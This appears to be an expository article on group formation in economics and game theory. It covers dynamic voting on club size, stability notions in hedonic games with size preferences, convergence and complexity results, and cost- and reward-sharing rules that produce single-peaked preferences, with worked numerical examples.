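The founders choose a club of 5, but the two newcomers give a majority to those who want 7. Founders who foresee this know that 5 will not last, so in the long run they are choosing between 3 and 7. The first member prefers 3 and the third prefers 7, so the second decides. If the second member ranks 3 above 7, the founders stay at 3, even though two of the three would rather have 5. If the second member ranks 7 above 3, they grow to 5, knowing that 7 will follow.

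The second member's vote also depends on how much they care about the future. Suppose sizes 3, 5 and 7 are worth 6, 10 and 2 per period to this member. Compared with staying at 3, growing to 5 brings a gain of 4 in the first period and a loss of 4 in every later period, when the group is at size 7. Let each period count δ times as much as the one before it, where δ is between 0 and 1. The later losses then add up to 4δ/(1 − δ), which is more than the gain of 4 when δ is above 1/2. A member with δ below 1/2 would vote to grow to 5.

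The founders could avoid the dilemma by permanently fixing the size at five or by admitting newcomers without a vote. Either way, the median founder gets a club of five.

*Dynamic voting in clubs* (Roberts 2015), first circulated in 1999, develops a general theory of such votes. People join in order of seniority, and in each period a majority of the current members chooses the next size. Single-peaked preferences over sizes do not guarantee a majority winner, because each choice leads to a sequence of later sizes. Roberts instead assumes that anyone further down the order gains more, or loses less, from a given enlargement than anyone ahead of them. The seven people in the example can have payoffs that satisfy this condition.

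Under this condition, an equilibrium exists in which the member of median seniority in effect decides at each step. The club either only grows or only shrinks until it reaches a size at which it stays.

Some of these final sizes, like size 7 in the example, are the median member's favourite. At others, like size 3, the median member would prefer a different size but fears the changes that would follow. Roberts shows that there are no final sizes of this second kind if members care little enough about the future. If members are very patient and there are no ties, a size is final exactly when its median member prefers it to every other final size. In the example, size 7 is final because its median member likes it best. Size 5 is not final, because its median member prefers 7, and size 3 is final because its median member prefers 3 to 7.

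Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012) build on Roberts's work and apply similar reasoning to constitutions and other arrangements in which current decisions determine who makes future ones.

If a club stays at its current size only because its members fear that admitting more people would lead to further growth, it will not return to that size once it has grown. For example, if the three founders somehow ended up with five members, the club would grow to seven and never return to three.

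### Clubs that want to grow and clubs that want to shrink

Cost-sharing can make a majority want the group to grow at every size. In one of Roberts's examples, members split the cost of a public good equally and vote on how much of it to provide. The median member already has their preferred amount. A few newcomers may shift that amount slightly, but this makes the median member only a little worse off, while each member's share of the cost falls immediately. Roberts suggests that the European Union may have this feature.

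In other clubs, such as a workers' cooperative that divides a fixed surplus, members want the club to be as small as possible, as long as they stay in it. Members who look ahead may still keep the club large. Suppose it can again have 3, 5 or 7 members and the most recent members leave first. In a club of five, the first three members vote to expel the other two. In a club of seven, the fourth member has the deciding vote and would like to cut the club to five. But the third member would then have the deciding vote, and the fourth would be expelled next. If expulsion is bad enough, the fourth member votes to stay at seven. If expulsion is only mildly bad, the fourth member may prefer one good period in a club of five before being expelled, and the club shrinks to three in two steps.

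### Friends, enemies and future votes

The effect of newcomers' votes is more complicated when members care who joins. In *Voting for Voters*, Barberà, Maschler and Shalev (2001) study a society that lasts for a known number of periods. One member's vote is enough to admit a candidate, and nobody leaves. In the simplest version, each member gains 1 for every period with a friend and loses slightly more than 1 for every period with an enemy.

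Members may delay admitting a friend. Suppose the society lasts two periods, and its only founder has one friend, who wants to bring in two people the founder dislikes. If the founder admits the friend at once, the founder gains 2 from two periods with the friend but loses 2 when the other two join in the second period. If the founder waits until the second period to admit the friend, the other two never get in and the founder gains 1.

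A member can even benefit from admitting an enemy, although members can bring in friends without anyone else's support. In an example by Barberà and colleagues, the society lasts four periods and its only founder has five friends. Each friend likes a different further candidate, all five of these candidates like Dov, and Dov likes Eli. Apart from these friendships, everyone dislikes everyone else.

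If the founder admits the five friends at the start, those friends bring in their own friends in the second period. They can do so safely because the newcomers will not admit Dov before the last period, fearing that he would bring in Eli. Ignoring the slightly greater weight of enemies, the founder gets 4 points, 20 for the friends minus 16 for the enemies.

The founder does better by also admitting Eli at the start. Nobody then has reason to fear that Dov will bring Eli in, so the five further candidates would admit Dov as soon as they could vote. The founder's friends dislike Dov, so they keep these five, who are their own friends, out until the last period. The founder loses 4 points over the four periods from admitting Eli and 5 from the late arrivals, which leaves 11.

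## Stable groups when agents care about size

When several groups can form at once, agents who disagree about size do not need to vote, because any agent unhappy with their group can try to move to another. Whether agents eventually stop moving depends on whether they need permission to join a group and whether several can move together.

### Nash, individual and core stability

A partition is Nash stable if no agent wants to move alone to another existing coalition or to be by itself. It is individually stable if no agent can gain from such a move without making a member of the receiving coalition worse off. It is core stable if no set of agents would all gain by leaving to form a coalition of their own.

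With size preferences, one can check Nash, individual and core stability by comparing a few numbers. An agent who moves from a coalition of size a to one of size b ends up in a coalition of size b + 1, and an agent who goes off alone ends up at size 1. The partition is Nash stable if no agent prefers any of these sizes to a. Under individual stability, a member of the receiving coalition can veto the move if they prefer b to b + 1. The partition is core stable if, for every size s, fewer than s agents prefer s to their present size, since any s such agents could leave together and gain.

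Suppose Ravi prefers to work alone and Lena prefers company. Both have single-peaked preferences, because any ranking of two sizes is single-peaked. If they share a table, Ravi leaves, and if they sit apart, Lena joins him, so no partition is Nash stable. But sitting apart is individually stable, because Ravi would object to Lena's move. It is also core stable, because only Lena would gain from sharing.

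*Hedonic Coalitions: Optimality and Stability* (Drèze and Greenberg, 1980) introduced individual stability. It suits groups that control their own membership. Brandt and colleagues mention shared flats, where residents decide who moves in, and the European Union, which admits a new country only if all current members agree.

One can also require consent from the coalition that the agent leaves. A stable partition then exists whatever the agents' preferences. Every permitted move makes one agent better off and nobody worse off, so the agents can never return to an earlier partition. But this rule can keep agents in coalitions they want to leave. If Ravi and Lena start at the same table, Ravi has to stay there, because Lena would be worse off if he left.

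Every Nash stable partition is individually stable, because no agent wants to move, whether or not the receiving coalition would allow it. But a Nash stable partition need not be core stable. Suppose four people are in one group and all rank sizes 2, 3, 4, 1 from best to worst. None wants to leave alone, so the partition is Nash stable, but any two would gain by leaving as a pair. If agents rank sizes strictly, every core stable partition is individually stable. A move that the receiving coalition allows would benefit both the mover and all of its members, and core stability rules out any coalition whose members would all gain by forming it.

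### Seven agents who want groups of three

Sometimes no partition satisfies all three notions, even when agents have identical single-peaked preferences. Suppose seven agents all rank coalition sizes 3-4-2-5-1-6-7, from most to least preferred, and consider two partitions.

| Sizes of the groups | Nash stable | Individually stable | Core stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 and 1 | no | yes | yes |
| 4 and 3 | yes | yes | no |

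When the groups have 3, 3 and 1 members, the lone agent would like to join a group of 3. The members of those groups prefer size 3 to size 4, so they refuse. If newcomers don't need permission, the agent joins anyway, leaving groups of 4 and 3.

Nobody in the group of four can then gain by moving alone, because joining the group of three would only make another group of four. But any three of the four can leave together to form a group of their favourite size, which leaves the fourth alone and brings back groups of 3, 3 and 1. No partition of these seven agents is both Nash stable and core stable, because a core stable partition can leave at most two agents outside groups of three.

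Like the three agents who all wanted pairs, these seven have the same preferences but cannot all have their favourite size. Either six agents get their first choice and one gets its fifth, or three get their first choice and four get their second. With six or nine agents, groups of three would give everyone their favourite size and be stable in every sense. A designer who gives everyone a peak at three therefore still has to consider the number of agents.

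It is no accident that these agents have a Nash stable partition. Suksompong proves that one always exists when all agents share a ranking of sizes, even if the ranking has valleys. For size preferences, the proof amounts to the following. Choose payoffs u that represent the shared ranking, and give a coalition of size s the score

F(s) = u(1) + u(2) + … + u(s)

When an agent moves from a coalition of size a to one of size b, the first coalition's score falls by u(a) and the second's rises by u(b + 1), so the total score changes by exactly what the agent gains. Every move that benefits the agent making it therefore raises the total. Since there are finitely many partitions, these moves must end, and the final partition is Nash stable.

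For example, the payoffs 2, 4, 6, 5, 3, 1 and 0 for sizes 1 to 7 represent the seven agents' ranking of group sizes. Groups of 3, 3 and 1 have a total score of 12 + 12 + 2 = 26, and groups of 4 and 3 have 17 + 12 = 29. The difference of 3 equals the lone agent's gain from joining a group of three.

This argument fails for Ravi and Lena because no single payoff function represents both of their rankings.

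### Building groups by permission

Bogomolnaia and Jackson proved that agents whose preferences are naturally single-peaked always have an individually stable partition. In their construction, all agents start alone and then make a particular sequence of moves between coalitions. Each move benefits the agent who makes it and harms nobody in the coalition that agent joins. No other partition would make every agent better off than the resulting one.

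In one example of such a sequence, five people are forming groups, and those with the largest peaks gather first. Pia's favourite size is 5, Quinn's and Rosa's is 4, and Tom's is 1. Sam ranks the sizes 2-3-4-1-5.

1. Quinn joins Pia, and Rosa then joins them both. Each step brings all the members closer to their peaks, so nobody objects.
2. Sam would most like to pair up with Tom, but Tom refuses. Sam therefore joins the group of three, whose members all welcome a fourth.
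3. Tom stays alone, which he likes best. Pia would like a fifth member, but Quinn and Rosa would now object even if Tom were willing.

With strict preferences, a group admits newcomers until its size reaches or passes a member's peak. The final partition is not Nash stable, because Sam would move in with Tom if Tom could not refuse.

*Hedonic Diversity Games* (Bredereck, Elkind and Igarashi, 2019) describes Bogomolnaia and Jackson's method as a natural decentralised process, because agents who follow its rules can form the groups themselves. The paper adapts the method to games in which agents care about the mix of two types in their group, such as junior and senior researchers at a conference dinner.

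### Why permitted moves come to an end

Brandt and colleagues show that if preferences are naturally single-peaked, every sequence of permitted moves ends in an individually stable partition, whatever the starting point and even if agents have ties in their rankings. Agents therefore do not need to follow the well-chosen order of moves that the construction relies on.

Suppose, for contradiction, that the moves could go on forever. There are only finitely many partitions, so the agents could repeat some cycle of moves. Let c be the size of the smallest coalition that anyone leaves during the cycle.

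1. At some point, an agent x must move from a larger coalition, of size a, into one that then has c members. To see this when c is at least 2, take a coalition of size c that someone leaves. Nobody moves away from the c − 1 people who remain, because their group is too small. The original coalition can therefore form again only if somebody first joins them. That agent cannot come from another coalition of size c, since the move would bring no gain. When c is 1, each departure from a one-member coalition reduces the number of coalitions, so somebody must later go off alone from a larger one.
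2. Agent x prefers c to a, so a is beyond its peak, and x likes no larger size better than a.
3. After this move, x can never be in a coalition of size a again. Its own moves only improve its position, and it can veto newcomers. When others leave, its coalition shrinks by one member at a time. As long as it has at least c members, its new size lies between c and a size that x prefers to a. With no valley between them, x prefers the new size to a as well. If the coalition drops below c, nobody leaves it until newcomers have brought it back to c.
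4. In an endless cycle, x would have to return to the coalition of size a. This is a contradiction.

Brandt and colleagues also show that if rankings are strict, n agents settle within O(n³) moves. They count moves to larger and to smaller coalitions separately. For moves to larger coalitions, they give each agent a score that stays below its peak and each coalition a score that stays below its size, so the total is always less than n². No move lowers this total, and each move to a larger coalition raises it by at least 1, so there are fewer than n² such moves.

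The limit on moves to smaller coalitions follows from the sum of the squared coalition sizes, which is at most n². Each move to a smaller coalition lowers this sum by at least 2, and each move to a larger one raises it by less than 2n, so there can be at most about n³ moves to smaller coalitions. A class of 20 pupils can make at most 400 moves to larger groups and about 8,000 to smaller ones. Brandt and colleagues leave open whether a similar limit holds when agents' preferences contain ties.

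The final groups can depend on the starting groups. If the seven agents who like groups of three start alone, they always end up in groups of 3, 3 and 1, because no group of three accepts a fourth member. If they start as one group of seven, one agent may leave, a second may join the first, and a third may join them. The moves then stop, with groups of 4 and 3. The four people who rank sizes 2-3-4-1 form two pairs if they start alone, but if they start as a group of four, they stay together, although all of them would prefer pairs.

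A partition that is stable in all three senses can still be improved for some people without affecting the others. Suppose five people are in a pair and a group of three. One member of the pair ranks sizes 3-2-4-1-5, one member of the three ranks them 2-3-1-4-5, and everyone else is in a group of their favourite size. These two would both gain by swapping places, but neither can gain by moving alone and no new coalition would benefit all its members, so someone would need to coordinate the swap.

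### When the axis is not the numerical order

The third step of the termination proof relies on sizes being in numerical order, so that each departure moves a coalition to the next size on the axis. On another axis, four and five may not be adjacent, so an agent who was happy in a group of five can strongly dislike a group of four.

Brandt and colleagues use this to construct two games, one with seven agents and one with fifteen, in which generally single-peaked preferences lead to endless moves. Each game has two restless agents (Una and Vic), a pair of agents who like small groups, and a block of identical agents who like larger ones. The block has three members in the smaller game and eleven in the larger. The rankings begin as follows, and sizes not listed are ranked at the bottom.

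| | Seven agents | Fifteen agents |
|---|---|---|
| Una | 2-3-5-4-1 | 2-3-13-12-1 |
| Vic | 5-3-2-1-4 | 13-3-2-1-12 |
| The pair | 3-2-1 | 3-2-1 |
| The block | 5-4-3-2-1 | 13-12-15-14-11-10-…-1 |

In the game with seven agents, the common axis is 1-2-3-5-4-6-7. On the numerical axis, Una's and Vic's preferences both have a valley at 4. Suppose Una and Vic start together, with the pair and the block as separate groups. The following moves are all permitted.

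| Una is with | Vic is with | Next move | Size change, seven agents | Size change, fifteen agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vic | Una | Vic joins the pair | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| nobody | the pair | Una joins the block | 1 to 4 | 1 to 12 |
| the block | the pair | Vic joins the block | 3 to 5 | 3 to 13 |
| the block and Vic | the block and Una | Una joins the pair | 5 to 3 | 13 to 3 |
| the pair | the block | Vic goes off alone | 4 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
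| the pair | nobody | Una joins Vic | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 |

After the last move, everyone is back where they began. The problem arises in the fourth row, where Una's departure shrinks Vic's group from his favourite size to one he likes less than being alone. Natural single-peakedness would rule this out because it doesn't allow a dip in his preferences at size 4.

The seven agents have an individually stable partition, but they may never reach it. In this partition, Una is alone and the others form two groups of three, each containing one member of the pair. That member refuses a fourth agent, so Una can't join either group. The agents can enter the endless cycle even if they all start alone.

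The fifteen agents have no individually stable partition. The eleven members of the block always end up together, because they want a large group and the members of the pair never stay in a group of more than three. The pair also stays together, so only Una's and Vic's places are left to settle. They can't both join the pair, because that would make a group of four. If both are alone, they team up, and if one is alone while the other is with the block, the one who is alone joins the block. The other possibilities are the six in the table, and each leads to the next.

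Before this example, the smallest known game with size preferences and no individually stable partition was Bogomolnaia and Jackson's, which has 63 agents. Brandt and colleagues conjecture that no such game has fewer than 15 agents.

Majority voting works when preferences are single-peaked on any common ordering of group sizes. When people split into separate groups, the guarantee that they will settle holds only if the designer makes preferences single-peaked in the numerical order of sizes.

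### When several agents can leave together

Individual stability guards against one person moving at a time. In practice, several people can also agree to leave together, and single-peaked preferences are then no longer enough to guarantee stability. *Core in a simple coalition formation game* (Sönmez, Banerjee and Konishi, 2001) shows that size preferences do not guarantee a core stable partition, even under further strong conditions. Fioravanti and colleagues point out that a game with only seven agents and single-peaked preferences can have no such partition.

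The following rankings of seven people are naturally single-peaked and show how this can happen.

| | Four friends | Yara | Zoe and Will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Second | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Third | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Fourth | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Fifth | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Sixth | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Worst | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the four friends and Yara form a group of five, leaving Zoe and Will as a pair. The friends want six, and Zoe and Will prefer six to two, so these six form a group and leave Yara behind. But Yara, Zoe and Will all prefer a group of three to what they now have, so they form one. This leaves the four friends on their own, and they and Yara can all gain by forming a group of five again.

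No other partition is core stable either. One can check this by the size of the largest group:

- If it has at most four members, the friends and Yara can all gain by forming a group of five.
- If it has five members, two people are outside it. When neither is one of the friends, these two and the four friends gain by forming a group of six. Otherwise, the two outsiders gain by forming a group of three with Zoe or Will, at least one of whom is in the group of five.
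- If it has six members, Yara, Zoe and Will gain by forming a group of three.
- If everyone is together, any six people gain by leaving the seventh out.

The division into the group of five and the pair of Zoe and Will is still individually stable. Zoe would like to join the five, but Yara objects to a sixth member. The difference is that Yara can keep a newcomer out of her group but cannot stop its other members from leaving.

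Of the 127 coalitions that the seven people could form, only the group of six without Yara would make all its members better off than they are in this partition. Fioravanti and colleagues generalise this idea. For size preferences, they give a fast method for finding a partition that only a small share of all possible coalitions can block, and this share shrinks quickly as the number of agents grows. This is reassuring if coalitions form by chance, but less so if people look for groups that suit them, because the six people without Yara may well find each other.

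A different condition, which Sönmez and colleagues call the top-coalition property, does guarantee a core stable partition. It requires every set of agents to contain a coalition whose members like it at least as much as any other coalition they could form within that set. This coalition can form first, since none of its members has a reason to leave it. Another can then form among the remaining agents, and so on. The preferences of Yara and the other six do not satisfy this property, because the friends want a group of six but cannot fill it with people who also like six best.

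### Agents who rank coalitions alike

Agents have the common ranking property if a single ranking of all coalitions represents everyone's preferences, with each agent comparing only the coalitions it could belong to. For example, the property holds when the members of each coalition divide its earnings equally and care only about their own share. It also holds when agents care only about the size of their coalition and all rank sizes the same way.

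Suksompong proves that these agents always have a partition that is both core stable and individually stable. One finds it by forming the highest-ranked coalition, then the highest-ranked coalition among the remaining agents, and so on, breaking ties in favor of the largest coalition. For the seven agents who like groups of three, this method gives groups of 3, 3 and 1.

The rule for breaking ties affects stability. Suppose three people like sizes 2 and 3 equally and like being alone less. If two of them form a pair, the third would want to join and the pair wouldn't mind, so the partition is not individually stable. Choosing the larger group when sizes are tied avoids this.

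But the same rule can be inefficient. If a fourth person with these preferences arrives and all four dislike groups of four, it forms a group of three and leaves one person alone, although two pairs would suit everybody. Caskurlu and Eser (2025), in *(Submodular) Hedonic Games with Common Ranking Property*, describe a way to choose a partition that avoids this problem. Their method lists the agents' payoffs in each partition from highest to lowest and picks the partition with the highest first entry, breaking ties by the second entry, and so on. The resulting partition is core stable, individually stable and efficient. In this example, the method selects the two pairs.

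A shared ranking of sizes guarantees a Nash stable partition, but the common ranking property does not. In an example by Caskurlu and Eser, agents 1 and 2 each get 3 if they work as a pair and 2 if they work alone. Agent 3 gets nothing alone, and any coalition that includes agent 3 gives each member at most 1. If 1 and 2 work together, agent 3 gains by joining them, and either of them then gains by leaving to work alone. When all agents share a ranking of sizes, nobody is in agent 3's position, because replacing one member with another never changes anyone's payoff.

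Core stability can also reduce total earnings. Suppose one of n workers can earn 10.1 alone, and all n earn 10 each if they work together, while every other coalition earns nothing. The first worker leaves to earn an extra 0.1, and the others earn nothing. Total earnings fall from 10n to 10.1, almost by a factor of n. Caskurlu and Eser show that losses can approach this factor even in games where each additional member adds less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one.

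### How hard it is to find a stable partition

When agents care only about size, one can easily check whether a given partition is stable by comparing sizes and counting agents. But finding a stable partition by checking every partition is impractical, because a class of 20 pupils can divide into groups in about 52 trillion ways.

*NP-completeness in hedonic games* (Ballester, 2004) shows that deciding whether a stable partition exists is NP-complete for size preferences, whether one asks for Nash, individual or core stability. A fast method for all cases would also give fast methods for a large class of other problems for which none is known, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Boehmer and Elkind report that the problem stays NP-complete for Nash stability even when each agent simply approves some sizes and rejects the rest.

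When preferences are naturally single-peaked, an individually stable partition always exists. Boehmer and Elkind note that Bogomolnaia and Jackson's construction finds one in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of agents. If preferences are also strict, an organiser can instead let people move between groups as they like and wait for them to settle.

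The search is even easier when all agents rank sizes the same way. The organiser forms as many groups of the best size as possible, then repeats this with the agents who are left. When agents rank coalitions alike but care about more than size, a similar method quickly finds an individually stable partition, but finding an efficient one is NP-hard.

Without any restriction on size preferences, it is hard even to predict what will happen when agents start moving. Brandt and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some sequence of permitted moves from a given partition leads to a stable one. Deciding whether every such sequence does is similarly hard, even if all agents have strict rankings.

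## Payoff rules that give each agent a preferred size

Several common ways of sharing costs and rewards give people single-peaked preferences over group sizes without further payments. Under these rules, an extra member helps the others while the group is small and hurts them once it is large. Small changes to the rules can create a valley in these preferences, where people like a mid-sized group less than a smaller or larger one.

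### Sharing a cost and putting up with a crowd

People who share a swimming pool each pay less when more people join, but the pool also gets more crowded. James Buchanan built his 1965 theory of clubs on this trade-off. A club in his sense shares something that can get crowded and that it can close to non-members. In a simple version, each member of a club of s people has the payoff

u(s) = B − C/s − k(s − 1)

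Here B is the value of using the pool, C is its total cost, which the members split equally, and k is the nuisance that each other member causes. When the club grows from s to s + 1 members, each member's share of the cost falls by C/s − C/(s + 1), which equals C/(s(s + 1)). The first difference is therefore

d(s) = C/(s(s + 1)) − k

The saving from one more member shrinks as the club grows, while the added nuisance stays the same. The payoff's first differences therefore strictly decrease, so the payoff is strictly concave and at most two neighbouring sizes can tie for best. With B = 60, C = 120 and k = 5, the payoffs are as follows.

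| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the cost | 120 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 24 | 20 | 17.1 |
| Crowding | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Payoff | −60 | −5 | 10 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 12.9 |
| First difference | +55 | +15 | +5 | +1 | −1 | −2.1 | −2.9 |

The payoff peaks at size 5 because the fifth member saves each of the others 6, which exceeds the loss from crowding, k = 5, while a sixth would save each of them only 4. If k is 4 instead, the sixth member's saving equals the crowding loss, and sizes 5 and 6 tie with a payoff of 20.

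One can rank any two sizes without computing the payoffs. For sizes a and b, with b the larger, subtracting one payoff from the other gives

u(b) − u(a) = (b − a)(C/(ab) − k)

A member therefore prefers the larger of two sizes exactly when their product is less than C/k. In the example C/k is 24, so the member prefers 7 to 3, is indifferent between 4 and 6, and prefers 3 to 9. The peak is 5 because 4 × 5 is less than 24 and 5 × 6 is more.

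If size could be any number, the best one would be the square root of C/k. Quadrupling the cost of the pool to 480 doubles the peak from 5 to 10, while tripling k to 15 instead lowers it from 5 to 3. Rounding the square root almost always gives the best whole number, failing only when C/k exceeds the product of two neighbouring sizes by less than a quarter. For example, if C/k is 30.2, the square root is about 5.495, which rounds to 5, but 6 is better because 5 × 6 is less than 30.2.

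Everyone wants the largest possible club when k is zero and wants to swim alone when C is zero. Agents can also prefer the largest size when there is no cost to share. Jackson and Nicolò mention computer operating systems and communication standards, which become more useful to each user as others adopt them.

Members can differ in how much they dislike large coalitions. With C = 120, three members whose values of k are 2, 5 and 15 have peaks at 8, 5 and 3. All three have single-peaked preferences on the numerical axis, so size 5 wins a majority vote. The profile is also single-crossing when members are ordered by k, because for any two sizes, the members who prefer the larger one have lower values of k than those who prefer the smaller. With an odd number of members and no ties, the majority ranking is therefore that of the member with the median k.

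The value B affects whether joining a club is worthwhile, but not how a member ranks clubs of different sizes. If going without a pool is worth 0, the member with B = 60 and k = 5 gains from joining a club of 3 to 10 people. With B = 40, no club is worth joining, although 5 is still the best size.

The option of going without a pool can create a valley in the payoffs. The payoff of −60 at size 1 is for someone who builds a pool alone, which few people would do. Someone who can go without gets 0 at size 1, −5 at size 2 and 10 at size 3, with a valley at size 2. If a club of two can also decide not to build, the valley disappears because sizes 1 and 2 both give 0, a tie that the weak definition allows.

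The formula assumes that every newcomer causes the same nuisance. Preferences also stay single-peaked if each newcomer causes at least as much nuisance as the one before, since the first differences of the payoff still fall. But sometimes early newcomers cause most of the nuisance, and preferences may then not be single-peaked. Suppose the fourth member ends the quiet, a nuisance of 20 to everyone, and later members add none. With B = 60 and C = 120, sizes 3 to 6 give payoffs of 20, 10, 16 and 20, so the payoff falls at size 4 and then rises again.

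### Dividing a group reward equally

A group may also earn something together and divide it. Let v(s) be the reward of a group of s people, so that each receives v(s)/s. A newcomer raises this share exactly when the newcomer adds more to the reward than each member currently receives:

v(s + 1)/(s + 1) − v(s)/s = [v(s + 1) − v(s) − v(s)/s] / (s + 1)

Members of a removal crew get in each other's way once there are too many of them. A new member raises the crew's average output per person only if they add more than the current average, just as a new exam mark raises a student's average only if it is above the old average.

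| Size of the crew | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added by the last member | 2 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Total reward | 2 | 8 | 18 | 26 | 30 | 32 |
| Equal share | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6.5 | 6 | 5.3 |

The third member adds the most to the total, but each member's share is largest when there are four. The fourth member adds 8, more than the 6 each member was receiving, so the share rises to 6.5. The fifth adds only 4, so the share falls even though the total still grows.

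Equal shares are single-peaked if the increments, meaning the amounts that successive members add, first rise and then fall. The proof starts by setting v(0) = 0, so that the first member's increment is v(1) and the equal share is the average of the increments so far.

1. While the increments rise, each newcomer adds at least as much as every earlier member, and so at least the average. The share does not fall.
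2. Suppose the increments have started to fall and a newcomer lowers the share. The newcomer's increment is then below the old average. The new average lies between the two, so it is still above that increment.
3. The next increment is no larger, so it is also below the average, and the share falls again. Once the share has fallen, it can never rise, which rules out a valley.

If the increments strictly rise and then strictly fall, only the two best sizes can tie.

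The swimming club satisfies this condition. Multiplying each member's payoff by the number of members gives totals of −60, −10, 30, 60, 80, 90 and 90 for sizes 1 to 7. The first increment is −60, because one person bears the whole cost of the pool, and the later ones are 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0. Members prefer size 5, but the total is highest at sizes 6 and 7, so an owner who collected the total would want a larger club than the members do.

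If the reward is concave and starts from zero, its increments never rise, so each newcomer adds at most the current average. The equal share therefore never rises as the group grows, and being alone is a best size. For example, if groups of one, two, three and four people pick 10, 18, 24 and 28 baskets of apples, their equal shares are 10, 9, 8 and 7 baskets. Nobody has a reason to team up, although each additional picker increases the total harvest. People prefer company only if the reward starts with a cost they can share, as the club's does, or has increments that rise at first.

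The members' favourite size may not maximise total earnings when somebody is left over. If only five people are available for the removal crew, a crew of four earns 26 and the fifth person earns 2 alone, for a total of 28. A crew of five would earn 30, but equal division would leave each of the original four 0.5 worse off, so under individual stability they can keep the fifth out. All five would gain if the fifth accepted 3 and the others split the remaining 27, but this would mean giving up equal division.

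### Prizes with a quota

A designer who wants groups of a particular size can offer a fixed prize to any group with at least that many members. If the prize is 60, split equally, and the quota is four, each member of a group of size one to six receives 0, 0, 0, 15, 12 and 10 respectively. The peak is at the quota, because a smaller group wins nothing and a larger one divides the same prize among more people. Sizes below the quota tie, so these preferences satisfy only the weak definition.

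William Riker applied this reasoning to politics in 1962. He argued that politicians who divide fixed spoils form minimal winning coalitions, which are just large enough to win. In a legislature of nine, five members can win spoils of 45 and take 9 each, while six would get only 7.5 each. When whole parties join a coalition, its size is the number of seats they hold. If three parties have four, three and two seats, any two of them have a majority, but the parties with three and two seats form the smallest one.

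The peak can lie above the quota when members are unreliable, and Riker expected larger coalitions when politicians lack information. Suppose each member of a coalition turns up for the vote with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and all members share the spoils if at least five turn up. The expected shares are as follows.

| Members of the coalition | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
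| Chance of winning | 59% | 89% | 97% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Expected share | 5.3 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 5.0 |

One spare member is worth having, but a second costs the others more than the extra safety is worth.

Equal division also keeps a winning coalition together. If the five winners receive 9 each, the other four legislators cannot attract any of them with an equal share in a new coalition of five, because that share would also be 9. But if the division is open to negotiation, the four can offer one of the winners 13 and keep 8 each. The new coalition is just as vulnerable, because its four losers can make a similar offer.

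### Second prizes, taxis and other sources of valleys

Adding a second quota usually makes each member's payoff fall and then rise again as the group grows. For example, suppose a group of two to five receives 12 and a group of six or more receives 60.

| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 60 |
| Equal share | 0 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.4 | 10 | 8.6 |

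People like groups of six best, and they prefer pairs to groups of three, four or five. The increments rise twice, at the second member and again at the sixth, so the theorem about equal shares does not apply. The valley would disappear if the larger prize were at most 14.4, because each member of a group of six would then receive no more than the 2.4 that each member of a group of five receives. It would also disappear if the second quota were three, because there would be no size between the quotas at which the share could fall.

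Costs that come in lumps have a similar effect. A taxi that seats four and costs 20 is cheapest per person when it is full. Groups of one to eight pay 20, 10, 6.7, 5, 8, 6.7, 5.7 and 5 each, so a group of five pays more per person than a group of four or six. Discounts that cut the price for groups of five, six and seven to 5 per person would remove the valley.

A choice between two facilities can create a valley even if each facility alone would give single-peaked preferences. In Buchanan's theory, a club chooses its facility and its membership together. Suppose the swimming club can build either the original pool or a larger one that costs 240 and has a nuisance of only 2 per member, with B = 60 for both.

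| Size | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pool | 16 | 15 | 12.9 | 10 | 6.7 | 3 | −0.9 |
| Large pool | 4 | 10 | 13.7 | 16 | 17.3 | 18 | 18.2 |
| Better of the two | 16 | 15 | 13.7 | 16 | 17.3 | 18 | 18.2 |

A club of seven is too big for the small pool but too small to share the cost of the large one comfortably. So a club of five that considers admitting one person at a time will stay at five, even though its members would prefer eleven.

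### When members differ

Under equal division, a member's payoff depends on group size alone only if the group's reward does. When members differ in ability, the reward usually depends on their abilities too. *Partnerships* (Farrell and Scotchmer, 1988) studies groups that divide their output equally, such as law firms. *Coalition Formation with Heterogeneous Agents* (Castañeda Álvarez, 2021) describes a group's output in that model as the sum of its members' abilities multiplied by a factor t(s) that grows with the group's size, s. Each member therefore receives t(s) times the group's average ability.

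Suppose four lawyers have abilities of 10, 8, 4 and 2, and t is 1, 1.5, 1.8 and 2 for groups of one to four. The most able lawyer can expect the following equal shares.

| Partners of the ablest lawyer | Equal share |
|---|---|
| Ability 8 | 13.5 |
| Abilities 8 and 4 | 13.2 |
| All three | 12 |
| Ability 4 | 10.5 |
| None | 10 |
| Ability 2 | 9 |

The most able lawyer ranks one pair first and another pair last, so this ranking depends on more than size. The two most able lawyers form one partnership, where each gets 13.5, and the other two form a second, where each gets 4.5. The total output is 36, although all four together would produce 48.

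Farrell and Scotchmer prove that a core stable partition always exists under equal sharing and is unique except in special cases. All members of a group receive the same share, so the agents have the common ranking property. But differences in ability make partnerships too small, because admitting a less able partner means subsidising that partner. If abilities are spread evenly over a range, abler people form larger partnerships, because the least able member's ability is proportionally closer to the group's average and so reduces the others' shares by a smaller proportion.

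Dividing output in proportion to ability restores size preferences. In a group of size s, an agent of ability x receives t(s)x, whoever the other members are. In the example, all four lawyers would work together and receive 20, 16, 8 and 4. The weakest would get slightly less than the 4.5 available under equal sharing, and everyone else would get more. Since t always rises with size in Castañeda Álvarez's model, everyone wants the largest possible group. If t had a single peak, everyone would most prefer the size at that peak, because multiplying t by a positive ability doesn't change how sizes rank.

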